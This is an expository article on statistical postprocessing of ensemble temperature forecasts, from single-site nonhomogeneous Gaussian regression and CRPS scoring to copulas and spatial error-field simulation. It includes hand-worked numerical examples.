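# Spatially Coherent Weather Forecasts from Statistical Postprocessing

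## What makes a weather forecast at one site calibrated?

Statistical postprocessing corrects a weather model's output using rules estimated from past forecasts and observations. Many national weather services run it routinely. It usually produces a probability distribution for one quantity at one place and time, such as tomorrow evening's temperature at a given station. But some decisions depend on many places at once. A road authority deciding whether to send out salt spreaders, for example, needs to consider the coldest point on a stretch of motorway. For such decisions, spatially coherent postprocessing builds on the single-site methods to produce a joint distribution for all the sites.

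### Ensemble forecasts and their faults

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and steps the equations of physics forward in time. Errors in that estimate grow as the model runs, and the model adds more errors because it only approximates processes smaller than its grid cells. Since the early 1990s, weather centres have therefore run their models several times with varied starting conditions or physics. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The forecast is usually less certain when the members disagree widely.

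Reading probabilities directly from the raw ensemble, such as a 30% chance of frost when three members in ten go below freezing, seldom works well. In *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, a review by authors from European weather services, Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) attribute this to model errors and to starting conditions with the wrong distribution. These give the forecasts the wrong amount of spread and make them biased, meaning that they repeatedly err in the same direction.

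An ensemble's spread is typically too small. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) point out in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* that most ensembles represent only some of the sources of uncertainty, and those only in part. They checked a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest of North America. If the observation behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to have any of the six ranks, so it should lie between the lowest and highest members 4/6 (about 67%) of the time. For temperature two days ahead, it did so 29% of the time.

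Forecasts from machine-learned weather models still need correction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs two operational ensembles, one from a physics-based model and one from a machine-learned model. Both often have systematic errors and poor calibration, according to Lakatos (2026) in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*.

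### Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed in 2005 what has become a standard correction for temperature. It goes by two names, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) and nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression (NGR). The predictive distribution is normal:

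y ~ N(a + b₁f₁ + … + b_M f_M, c + dS²)

Here y is the temperature to be forecast at the site, f₁ to f_M are the forecasts of the M ensemble members for that site, and S² is the variance of those forecasts. The intercept a removes a constant bias. The coefficients b₁ to b_M weight the members, and a member that adds little information to the others gets a small weight. The second argument of N is the variance, and its coefficients c and d may not be negative. "Nonhomogeneous" refers to this variance, which changes from day to day with the spread of the ensemble. If the spread does not help predict the size of the error, the fitted d is close to zero and the variance is approximately c.

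When two members produce nearly identical forecasts, the fit can give one of them a negative weight, so that a warmer forecast from that member lowers the predicted temperature. Gneiting and colleagues found that a version with non-negative weights forecast equally well and was easier to interpret. If the members differ only by random perturbations, there is no reason to weight them differently, so a single coefficient on the ensemble mean replaces b₁ to b_M.

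The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that five members give 2.6, 1.8, 3.4, 3.0 and 4.2 °C for a station tomorrow evening. Their mean is 3.0 and their variance S² is 0.8 (the squared deviations sum to 3.2, divided by four). Suppose also that recent data have yielded a = −1.0, weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, c = 3.2 and d = 1.0. Then

mean = −1.0 + 0.3(2.6) + 0.1(1.8) + 0.3(3.4) + 0.2(3.0) + 0.1(4.2) = 2.0 °C

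variance = 3.2 + 1.0(0.8) = 4.0, so the standard deviation is 2.0 °C.

The forecast is N(2, 4). Freezing point is one standard deviation below the forecast mean, so the chance of frost is about 16%, even though all five ensemble members were above freezing.

The main alternative to NGR is Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which Raftery and colleagues adapted to ensembles. BMA centers a normal distribution on each bias-corrected member and averages them, with weights that reflect each member's recent performance. The resulting distribution can have more than one peak, unlike NGR's single normal distribution.

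### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast method is calibrated if events occur about as often as it predicts. For example, when it gives an event a 16% probability, the event should occur about 16% of the time. In other words, the observation should look like a random draw from the predictive distribution. Calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and observations, and judging it requires more than one day of data.

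The standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT). Write F for the predictive cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than x. The PIT is the value of this function at the observation y:

PIT = F(y)

If the station in the example records 1.0 °C, the standardised error (observation minus predictive mean, divided by the predictive standard deviation) is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and the PIT is 0.31. For a calibrated method, the PIT values from many days are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

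A raw ensemble has no smooth distribution function, so forecasters use the verification rank histogram instead. They sort the M members and the observation together, note the rank of the observation from 1 to M + 1, and count the ranks over many days. In the example 1.0 °C lies below all five members and has rank 1. Both histograms read the same way:

| Shape | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Flat | Consistent with calibration |
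| U | Distributions too narrow: the observation falls in the tails too often |
| Hump | Distributions too wide: the observation falls near the middle too often |
| Triangle | Bias towards warm or cold |

Coverage is a coarser check. A central prediction interval with nominal coverage 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile of F to the 1 − α/2 quantile, and its empirical coverage is the share of observations that fall inside. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the interval's width is 2zσ, where z is the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. A fair comparison between NGR and the range of an M-member ensemble uses the nominal level (M − 1)/(M + 1), which is 66.7% for five members and 90.5% for twenty. At the 66.7% level, the hand-worked forecast gives an interval from about 0.1 to 3.9 °C, which contains the observation, while the ensemble range of 1.8 to 4.2 °C does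 not.

Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions. It depends only on the forecasts, and forecasters usually measure it by the average width of their intervals. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, and they use a small simulation to show why a flat PIT histogram is not enough. The state of the weather, μ, varies from day to day as N(0, 1), and the observation then follows N(μ, 1). One forecaster sees μ and issues N(μ, 1), while another ignores it and issues the long-run distribution N(0, 2) every day. Both have flat PIT histograms, but the first forecaster's 90% intervals have an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the second, so anyone using the forecasts to make a decision would prefer the first.

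### The CRPS and proper scores

To rank forecasts, one wants a single number that reflects both calibration and sharpness. The usual choice for one quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is the distribution function of a perfect forecast, a step at the observed value, and the score is the accumulated squared gap between that step and F. Lower is better. An equivalent form is

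CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from F and E denotes an average over such draws. The first term measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the observation, and the second subtracts an allowance for its spread. The score has the unit of the observation, and for a forecast of a single value it reduces to the absolute error.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ for the standard normal distribution function and density,

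CRPS = σ { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }

In the example, σ = 2 and z = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.66 °C. The second form gives the raw ensemble a score of 2.00 − 0.45 = 1.55 °C. If the station had recorded 3.0 °C, NGR would again have scored 0.66 °C, but the raw ensemble would have scored only 0.19 °C, because a narrow forecast does very well on days when it happens to be right. The scores are therefore meaningful only when averaged over many days.

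That average is a fair basis for comparison because the CRPS is proper. A scoring rule is proper if, when observations follow a distribution G, no forecast has a lower expected score than G, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a proper rule, forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the reward were the predictive density at the observed value, the best strategy would be to put nearly all the probability on the most likely temperature and hide the uncertainty.

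Forecasters also use the CRPS to fit NGR. They take a rolling window of recent days, write the average CRPS over those days as a function of a, b₁ to b_M, c and d, and search numerically for the values that minimise it. They repeat the fit each day as the window moves forward. In the 2005 study, Gneiting and colleagues tried windows of 19 to 62 days on pressure forecasts and chose 40 days. Errors fell sharply as the window lengthened to about 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, presumably because the models' biases change with the season.

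They also compared this fit with maximum likelihood, the classical method, which minimises the negative logarithm of the predictive density at the observation. That score is also proper, but its penalty grows with the square of the standardised error, while the CRPS grows only linearly, so large errors on a few days can inflate the estimated variance. For temperature, the 66.7% intervals covered 72.7% of observations under maximum likelihood and 68.6% under the CRPS fit, whose intervals were about half a degree narrower.

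### One set of coefficients, or one for each site

The average in the fit can run over all stations in a region or over one station alone. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (Möller, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this choice as a trade-off between bias and noise. Regional coefficients are stable because they are estimated from plenty of data, but they leave strong biases at individual sites, for instance where the model's smoothed terrain puts a valley station at the wrong height. Local coefficients remove most of that bias but are much noisier. They also exist only where there is a station, whereas regional coefficients apply anywhere the ensemble provides a forecast.

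The German set-up of Feldmann, Scheuerer and Thorarinsdottir (2014), in *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression*, illustrates the noise. With 20 ensemble members, the full model has 23 coefficients, and the 25-day window contains at most 25 observations per station. Pooling the stations, of which about 340 reported on an average day, raises that to roughly 8,500. Purely local fits therefore need longer windows or fewer coefficients. A compromise, which Lakatos calls semi-local, is to group stations with similar forecasts or climates and fit one set of coefficients to each group.

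Regional fitting can also make the forecast distribution at a site both off-centre and too wide, because the shared variance has to account for the biases of individual sites. When PIT values are pooled over the region, warm errors at some stations can offset cold errors at others, and the histogram may look flat even though few stations have calibrated forecasts. Plotting a separate histogram for each station would reveal the miscalibration.

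Scheuerer and Büermann (2013), in *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature*, found a way to keep shared coefficients and still adapt to each site. They work with anomalies, that is, departures from the recent local average. In the version that Feldmann and colleagues use, the forecast for site s is

y_s ~ N(ȳ_s + b₁(f₁s − f̄₁s) + … + b_M(f_Ms − f̄_Ms), cξ_s² + dS_s²)

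where ȳ_s is the average observed temperature at the site over the training window and f̄₁s to f̄_Ms are the members' average forecasts there. Suppose the forecasts for a valley station have averaged 4.0 °C while the thermometer has averaged 2.5. If every member now gives a value 2 degrees above its own average and the weights sum to 0.9, the predictive mean is 2.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.3 °C. At a neighbouring station with the same forecasts and an observed average of 4.0, the same weights give 5.8 °C. The local averages have dealt with the difference between the sites, and what remains for the weights to describe, the departure from average, varies much more smoothly across the map.

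The variance also adapts to the site through the new term ξ_s², which is the regression's mean squared error there over the window. A station where recent forecasts have been poor therefore gets a wider distribution, even if the ensemble spread there is small. In the German data, these changes shortened the 90.5% intervals by about a tenth but also slightly lowered coverage. The method needs a recent record at the site. Where there is none, the forecaster has to interpolate ȳ_s and ξ_s² from the surrounding stations.

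However the coefficients are obtained, the result is a marginal distribution, the distribution for one site considered alone. *COBASE* (2025), a paper on postprocessing several quantities together, notes that the method does not capture dependence across locations. This is because each term in the fitting criterion contains only one station's distribution and observation, even when the criterion sums over hundreds of stations. Every PIT value, rank and interval above also concerns one site at a time.

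## Why do calibrated forecasts at separate sites not add up to a joint forecast?

Calibrated temperature forecasts for every station in a network give the chance of frost at each station, but not the chance that two stations freeze on the same night. Joint distributions with the same marginal distributions can give very different probabilities for that event.

### Sklar's theorem

Write Y₁, …, Y_L for the temperatures at L sites and F₁, …, F_L for their marginal distribution functions. The joint distribution function F(y₁, …, y_L) is the probability that the temperature at every site is at or below that site's threshold at the same time. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that any joint distribution with these marginals has the form

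F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L))

The function C, called the copula, takes the single-site probabilities and returns the joint probability. It is the joint distribution function of the PIT values F₁(Y₁), …, F_L(Y_L). Calibration at each site makes each PIT value uniform between 0 and 1, and the copula describes whether a high PIT value at one site tends to go with a high one at another.

Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, conclude from the theorem that single-site postprocessing is compatible with any kind of dependence, provided that the forecaster specifies a suitable copula. The forecaster can therefore calibrate the sites first and deal with the dependence afterwards, but calibrating the sites does nothing to determine the dependence between them.

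Suppose two sites each have a 10% chance of frost. Under the copula C(u, v) = uv, frost at one site is independent of frost at the other, and the chance that both freeze is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Under the copula C(u, v) = min(u, v), the two are completely dependent, and the chance is 10%. Both joint forecasts have the same PIT histogram and CRPS at each site, so no single-site check can distinguish them.

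Temperature varies continuously, so each joint distribution of temperatures has exactly one copula. But rainfall has a positive probability of being zero, so its distribution function jumps at zero, and the copula is not unique for probabilities inside the jump.

### How separate calibration loses the link

A raw ensemble contains information about dependence between sites. If a cold front arrives early in one member, that member's temperatures are lower at all the stations behind the front. Comparing the members' values at two stations therefore gives some idea of how the forecast errors there are related.

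NGR discards the ensemble's information about how stations vary together when it summarises the ensemble. When the members differ only by random perturbations, the predictive distribution at a station depends only on the mean and variance of the members there. Shuffling the member numbers at only one station would destroy any agreement between that station and its neighbours, but it would not change the mean, the variance or the calibrated forecast. If the members have separate weights, the shuffle does change the fitted mean, but the output is still two numbers per station, with no term for a pair of stations.

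Many applications need scenarios, which are sets of values covering every site, so the forecaster has to draw values from the calibrated distributions. The first values drawn for Berlin and Hamburg may both be labelled "member 1", but they no longer belong to the same model run. Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas*, conclude that postprocessing each quantity individually "offers no information regarding the joint distribution".

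Schefzik and colleagues illustrated the loss with a 50-member European ensemble. In the raw forecast, members that were warmer in Berlin tended to be warmer in Hamburg too, and warmer members tended to have lower pressure. The researchers then applied Bayesian model averaging (BMA) to each quantity and sampled each distribution separately, which corrected the systematic errors but removed these relationships. They also mapped temperature on 1,221 grid boxes over Germany and its surroundings. A single BMA model for all the boxes kept the distributions consistent from one box to the next, but the independent samples still produced noisy, incoherent maps.

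A map of the predictive means from the same forecast can still look smooth, because the weather model predicts similar temperatures at neighbouring sites. But the forecast does not represent how the errors at those sites are related. If one site turns out 2 degrees colder than forecast, the next one is usually colder than forecast too. *Combining Spatial Statistical and Ensemble Information in Probabilistic Weather Forecasts* (Berrocal, Raftery and Gneiting, 2007) describes strong spatial correlation between such errors as typical.

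Some methods avoid the problem. Member-by-member postprocessing adjusts the values of each run instead of replacing them with a distribution. Vannitsem and colleagues note that this automatically preserves the ensemble's dependence for continuous quantities such as temperature. Methods that issue predictive distributions, including NGR and BMA, need an additional step to restore that dependence.

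### Ten sites with correlated errors

Suppose that ten stations have calibrated normal forecasts with the same mean, and that the error at each has a standard deviation of σ = 2 °C. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors at any two stations. Real correlations weaken with distance, but using a single value for all pairs keeps the formulas short. The example below compares ρ = 0, which independent sampling assumes, with ρ = 0.6.

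**The average.** The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. With n stations, there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to obtain the mean divides its variance by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For ten independent stations, the variance of the mean is 4/10 = 0.4, so its standard deviation is 0.63 °C. With ρ = 0.6, the variance is 4 × 6.4/10 = 2.56 and the standard deviation rises to 1.60 °C, because correlated errors cancel much less when averaged.

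A forecaster who ignores the correlation is therefore much too certain about the regional average. The chance that the average comes out more than 2 °C above its forecast is about 11% with ρ = 0.6, but less than one in a thousand under independence. A denser network would not help much, because as n grows, the standard deviation falls towards σ√ρ, or 1.55 °C, rather than towards zero as it would under independence.

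**The difference between two sites.** Here the covariance enters with a minus sign:

Var(e₁ − e₂) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the forecast at each of two stations has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the temperature difference between them has a standard deviation of √8 = 2.83 °C when the errors are independent and √3.2 = 1.79 °C when their correlation is ρ = 0.6. Errors that both stations share cancel in the difference, so ignoring the correlation overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

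**The minimum.** For normal errors with a common positive correlation, one can split each error into a part that all stations share and a part of its own:

eᵢ = σ(√ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Uᵢ)

where Z and U₁, …, U₁₀ are independent standard normal variables. The variance of eᵢ is σ²(ρ + 1 − ρ) = σ², and two different errors have only Z in common, which gives them a covariance of ρσ², as required. The shared part moves all ten stations up or down together and averages to zero, so it has no effect on how far the coldest station lies, on average, below the common mean. Only the separate parts matter:

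E(minimum error) = −σ√(1 − ρ) m_n

Here m_n is the expected size of the largest of n independent standard normal values (by symmetry, the smallest lies equally far below zero). Its formula is

m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

because any of the n values may be the largest, with density φ(x), while the other n − 1 all lie below it. For n = 10 the integral is 1.539. The expected minimum is thus 2 × 1.539 = 3.08 °C below the common mean under independence, but only 3.08 × √0.4 = 1.95 °C below it with ρ = 0.6.

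The independent forecast of the minimum is also too narrow. The smallest of ten independent standard normal values has a variance of 0.344, so the independent forecast gives the minimum a standard deviation of 2√0.344 = 1.17 °C. Including the shared part raises the standard deviation to 2√(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.344) = 1.72 °C.

Feldmann and colleagues saw the same distortions in their German data. Without a spatial model, the forecasts overestimated temperature differences between stations within 50 km of each other and underestimated the minimum temperature along a stretch of motorway.

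### The chance of frost somewhere

If the common mean is 2.56 °C, freezing point lies 1.28 standard deviations below it, and each station has a 10% chance of frost. The expected temperature at the coldest station is then below freezing under independence (−0.5 °C) but above freezing with ρ = 0.6 (+0.6 °C).

If the stations are independent, the chance that none of them freezes is 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, so the chance of frost somewhere is 65%. If they are completely dependent, either all of them freeze or none does, so the chance of frost somewhere is 10%.

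The marginals alone allow an even wider range. The chance of frost somewhere is at least 10%, the chance at any one station, and at most 100%, the sum of the ten chances. To reach the upper limit, exactly one station would have to freeze every night, and each station would have to freeze one night in ten. Such weather is unrealistic, but it would be consistent with ten perfectly calibrated single-site forecasts.

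If the errors are normal and positively correlated, the chance of frost at one or more of the ten stations lies between 10% and 65%. At ρ = 0.6 it is about 36%. Once the shared part of the error, Z, is fixed, the stations are independent, so one can calculate the chance of no frost at any of them, average it over Z, and subtract the result from 1.

Assuming independence understates the chance that all ten stations freeze, giving 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, compared with about 0.4% at ρ = 0.6. A forecaster who ignores positive correlation therefore overestimates the chance of scattered frost and greatly underestimates the chance of widespread frost.

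### Independent draws and paired quantiles

Forecasters who don't explicitly choose a copula still get one by default from the way they turn the marginal distributions into scenarios.

One default is to draw a random value at each site. Unless something ties the draws together, this gives the independence copula.

The other default avoids random draws, because a small random sample can represent a distribution poorly. Many forecasters instead take equally spaced quantiles. For M scenarios, these are the values that the temperature stays below with probability 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1) and so on up to M/(M + 1). According to *COBASE*, such quantiles generally perform better than random draws, particularly for extremes. But they come out in ascending order, so putting the lowest quantile from every site into scenario 1, the second lowest into scenario 2 and so on makes the sites completely dependent.

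With nine scenarios for the ten stations above, each scenario would have the same temperature at all stations, with 0.0 °C in scenario 1, 2.6 °C in scenario 5 and 5.1 °C in scenario 9. If the stations had different means and standard deviations, each scenario would be the map of means plus a fixed multiple of the map of standard deviations. Such a map can look smooth and plausible, so this mistake is harder to spot than drawing independently at each station, which produces speckled maps.

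| For ten stations, σ = 2 °C | Independent draws | ρ = 0.6 | Quantiles paired in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the mean | 0.63 °C | 1.60 °C | 2.00 °C |
| Standard deviation of a two-site difference | 2.83 °C | 1.79 °C | 0 °C |
| Expected minimum, below the common mean | 3.08 °C | 1.95 °C | 0 °C |
| Chance of frost somewhere | 65% | 36% | 10% |
| Chance of frost everywhere | 1 in 10 billion | 0.4% | 10% |

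The last column gives the values for complete dependence, which a finite set of quantiles only approximates. If the true correlation is 0.6, the two defaults are wrong in opposite directions in every row.

Single-site postprocessing does not assign quantiles to numbered ensemble members, so their order is arbitrary. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) therefore obtains a reference forecast without spatial modelling by averaging the results over 100 different assignments of quantiles to members. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues, 2022) derives three such reference forecasts, from random draws, equally spaced quantiles and stratified samples (one random draw from each of K equally probable slices of the distribution). The paper calls all three "independent", which refers to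 how the forecasts were calibrated. Quantiles or stratified samples left in ascending order would still be strongly dependent across sites.

*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) directly compares the two defaults, independence and complete dependence, although for successive days instead of separate sites. The researchers used three-day rainfall forecasts for 245 stations in and around Switzerland. They calibrated each day separately, then joined the same 21 quantiles per day in several ways, so that only the dependence between days differed. Assuming complete dependence clearly overstated the dependence and gave the worst overall scores. Assuming independence slightly understated it, but scored about as well as two methods that model the dependence, which suggests that little correlation remained between the errors on successive days.

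Assuming complete dependence did better than assuming independence on several scores that focus on heavy rain on all three days, though the differences were small compared with their standard errors. Assuming independence makes runs of very wet days too rare in the forecast, so it may be worse for users who care mainly about such runs than the overall scores suggest.

The harm from assuming independence also depends on the distance between sites. Schefzik and colleagues found negligible correlation between temperature errors in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg, which are roughly 250 to 400 km apart. Restoring the ensemble's dependence between these cities made hardly any difference to the temperature forecasts, but it clearly improved the pressure forecasts because pressure errors are correlated over much longer distances.

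### Who needs the joint distribution

Suppose a road authority sends out salt spreaders whenever the chance of frost somewhere on the route exceeds 50%. In the ten-site example, it would send them out if it used the 65% forecast, which assumes the sites are independent, but not if it used the correct forecast of 36%. Over a winter, using the first forecast would waste a good deal of salt.

River forecasters need the total rainfall over a catchment. A total behaves like an average, so treating the sites as independent makes its forecast too certain. The forecast then underestimates the chance of the extreme totals that cause floods. Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues add that the combination of rain and temperature matters, particularly near 0 °C, where a small temperature error can change the forecast from rain to snow.

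In energy supply, the dependence can be between different quantities. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, notes that forecasts of power generation and demand may each be calibrated and still, together, substantially underestimate the risk of a shortfall or surplus. If generation tends to be lower than expected when demand is higher than expected, as it might on a cold, windless evening, ρ is negative. The term −2ρσ² in the formula for a difference is then positive, so the gap between generation and demand varies more than it would under independence.

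Flight planners need to know whether poor visibility will affect several locations at once, such as an aircraft's destination and its diversion airport. If each airport has a 10% chance of fog, the chance of fog at both is 1% when the two events are independent and 10% when they always coincide.

A user concerned with one site at one time does not need a joint forecast. For example, an orchard owner deciding whether to protect the blossom tonight needs only the marginal distribution for the orchard. But if the decision depends on how long the frost lasts, the owner needs a joint distribution over the hours of the night.

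The marginals are also enough to calculate the expected value of any sum of single-site terms. The expected regional average is the average of the site means, whatever the copula. The expected number of frosty stations in the example is 10 × 10% = 1 in every column of the table. If each of ten depots treats only its own road, using only its own forecast to decide, their expected total cost depends only on the ten marginal distributions. The joint distribution would matter if the depots had to share a limited number of lorries, because the chance of running out depends on how many roads freeze on the same night.

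## How does scaling a simulated error field restore spatial dependence?

Feldmann and colleagues proposed spatial NGR to turn calibrated temperature forecasts for separate sites into a joint forecast. The forecaster simulates correlated standardised errors, one for each site, then multiplies each error by the site's predictive standard deviation and adds the result to the site's calibrated mean. Each simulation gives one possible temperature field, and many simulations together represent the joint distribution.

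### The construction

For n sites, the forecast is

Y = μ + DẼ

Y is the vector of temperatures to be forecast, and μ is the vector of NGR means. The matrix D has the predictive standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Ẽ by D scales each site's standardised error by that site's standard deviation, so the temperature at site i is μᵢ + σᵢẽᵢ.

The standardised errors have two parts:

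Ẽ = √(1 − θ) E₁ + √θ E₂

E₁ and E₂ are independent of each other, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 at every site. The correlation between the values of E₁ at two sites decays exponentially with the distance between them. E₂ is uncorrelated from site to site and represents the nugget, the part of the error that comes from instruments and from weather too local for the station network to resolve. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the nugget's share of the variance.

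Only E₁ contributes to the correlation between two different sites i and j, which is

P_ij = (1 − θ) exp(−d_ij / r)

where d_ij is the distance between them and r is the range. Gel, Raftery and Gneiting (2003), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Mesoscale Weather Field Forecasting*, point out that the exponential factor falls to 0.05 at a distance of 3r. If r is 100 km, sites more than 300 km apart have nearly independent errors. At the other extreme, with θ = 0.1, the correlation between two stations in the same village is at most 0.9. A nugget of 10% of the variance is larger than it sounds, because it has √0.1, or 32%, of the standard deviation. At a site where σ is 2 °C, it adds local noise of 0.63 °C.

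Together with ones on the diagonal, these correlations form the matrix P. The joint forecast is a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix

Σ = DPD

The entry of Σ for sites i and j is σᵢσⱼP_ij.

In this formula, NGR supplies a new D for every forecast, so the simulated errors are larger on days when the ensemble spread is large and at sites that are hard to forecast. P changes more slowly because it depends only on distance and on the parameters θ and r, which forecasters estimate from recent standardised errors. Because P can be calculated for any pair of points on the map, forecasters can also simulate errors at places without a station, provided that NGR gives a mean and a standard deviation there.

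The idea of adding simulated errors to a forecast comes from geostatistical output perturbation (GOP), which Gel and her co-authors developed for a single run of a weather model.

### Why each site keeps its calibrated forecast

Written out for one site, the construction is

yᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ(√(1 − θ) E₁ᵢ + √θ E₂ᵢ)

A sum of independent normal variables is normal. The sum in the brackets has mean 0 and variance (1 − θ) + θ = 1. Multiplying it by σᵢ and adding μᵢ gives

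yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ²)

which is exactly the marginal distribution that NGR issued for the site. Neither θ nor r appears in it. A poor estimate of the range therefore damages the joint forecast but leaves the PIT value, interval and CRPS at every single site as they were.

The scaling also preserves the correlations. The covariance of yᵢ and yⱼ is σᵢσⱼP_ij, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives back P_ij.

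The proof depends on Ẽ having unit variance before the scaling. If its variance were v instead of 1, every site would have a predictive variance of vσᵢ², and the forecasts would lose the calibration that NGR gave them. The square roots in the weights keep the variance at 1. With weights of 1 − θ and θ instead, and θ = 0.1, the variance would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Every predictive standard deviation would be about 9% too small, and a 90% interval would contain the observation only 86% of the time. Simulating errors in degrees and then multiplying by D would count the uncertainty twice. At a site with σ = 2, simulated errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C would produce a predictive standard deviation of 4 instead of 2.

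The diagonal entries of D should be the predictive standard deviations, as in the original paper. *Aspects of Spatial Postprocessing for Global Temperature Forecasts* (Feldmann, 2022) uses the predictive variances instead when summarising the method, which would give a site with σ = 2 a variance of 16 rather than 4.

P must also give every weighted sum of the errors a variance of at least zero, and some tables of plausible correlations fail this condition. Suppose that sites A and B had a correlation of 0.9, B and C also 0.9, and A and C zero. With unit variances, the variance of e_A − e_B + e_C would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −0.6, which is impossible. The exponential formula meets the condition for any set of points on a flat map. Scaling preserves it, because any weighted sum of the scaled errors is also a weighted sum of the unscaled ones.

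### Three sites by hand

Let three stations lie along a road. A and B are 50 km apart, B and C 150 km, and A and C 200 km. Take r = 100 km and θ = 0.1. The correlations are

A and B: 0.9 × exp(−0.5) = 0.546

B and C: 0.9 × exp(−1.5) = 0.201

A and C: 0.9 × exp(−2) = 0.122

NGR has given the stations means of 2, 1 and −3 °C and standard deviations of 1.5, 2 and 3 °C.

A random number generator produces independent values, so the forecaster needs a way to correlate them. The usual method is the Cholesky factorisation, which finds a matrix L with zeros above its diagonal such that LLᵀ = P. If z is a vector of independent standard normal values, then Lz has covariance matrix LLᵀ and thus the required correlations. Here the factor is

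| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.546 | 0.838 | 0 |
| C | 0.122 | 0.160 | 0.980 |

The first column repeats the correlations with A. The entry 0.838 is √(1 − 0.546²), which brings the variance at B up to 1. The entry 0.160 is (0.201 − 0.546 × 0.122)/0.838, which gives B and C their correlation of 0.201. The entry 0.980 is √(1 − 0.122² − 0.160²), which brings the variance at C up to 1.

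Suppose that the generator produces z = (1.0, −0.5, 0.3). The standardised errors are

A: 1.0

B: 0.546(1.0) + 0.838(−0.5) = 0.127

C: 0.122(1.0) + 0.160(−0.5) + 0.980(0.3) = 0.336

Scaling them and adding the means gives the temperatures:

A: 2 + 1.5(1.0) = 3.5 °C

B: 1 + 2(0.127) = 1.25 °C

C: −3 + 3(0.336) = −2.0 °C

Without the correlations, the same three random numbers would have given 3.5, 0.0 and −2.1 °C. The difference is largest at B. Its own random number is negative, but the warmer-than-forecast temperature at A, only 50 km away, more than offsets that.

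Over many draws, each station's chance of frost is unchanged, at 9% for A and 31% for B. The chance of frost at both A and B is about 6.5%, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. The standard deviation of the temperature difference between them falls from 2.5 to 1.7 °C.

### How many fields to simulate

To forecast a quantity that involves several sites, the forecaster calculates it in each simulated field. For example, the coldest temperatures from each field form a sample from the distribution of the minimum, and the share of fields with frost at one or more sites estimates the chance of frost somewhere. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) notes that the size of the raw ensemble does not limit the number of simulated fields. A weather centre with 20 model runs can simulate 10,000 fields.

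Some users need only a few fields, for instance as input to a river model that is slow to run. Such a small random sample represents each site's calibrated distribution poorly. For example, the average of seventeen draws from N(2, 4) has a standard error of 2/√17 = 0.49 °C. According to *COBASE*, this sampling noise has limited methods that simulate from a fitted joint distribution.

That paper's remedy uses only the ranks of the simulated values at each site. The forecaster takes equally spaced quantiles of the site's calibrated distribution and assigns them to the fields in the order of the simulated values. If field 3 has the highest simulated value at A and the second highest at B, it gets the highest quantile at A and the second highest at B. Each site then has an evenly spaced sample, and the simulation still supplies the dependence between sites, although 17 fields can represent it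 only roughly.

### Simulating fields on a large grid

Cholesky factorisation is fast enough for a station network. For the 514 German stations in the study by Feldmann and colleagues, it requires about n³/3, or 45 million, arithmetic operations, which a laptop performs in a fraction of a second. But the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of points. In 2003, Gel and colleagues considered the method infeasible for their grid of about 10,000 points. Computers can now handle that size easily, but weather models' grids have also become finer. The German model's grid has 421 × 461, or 194,081, points. Its correlation matrix would take up about 300 gigabytes, and factorising it would require about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would take nearly seven hours at 100 billion operations a second.

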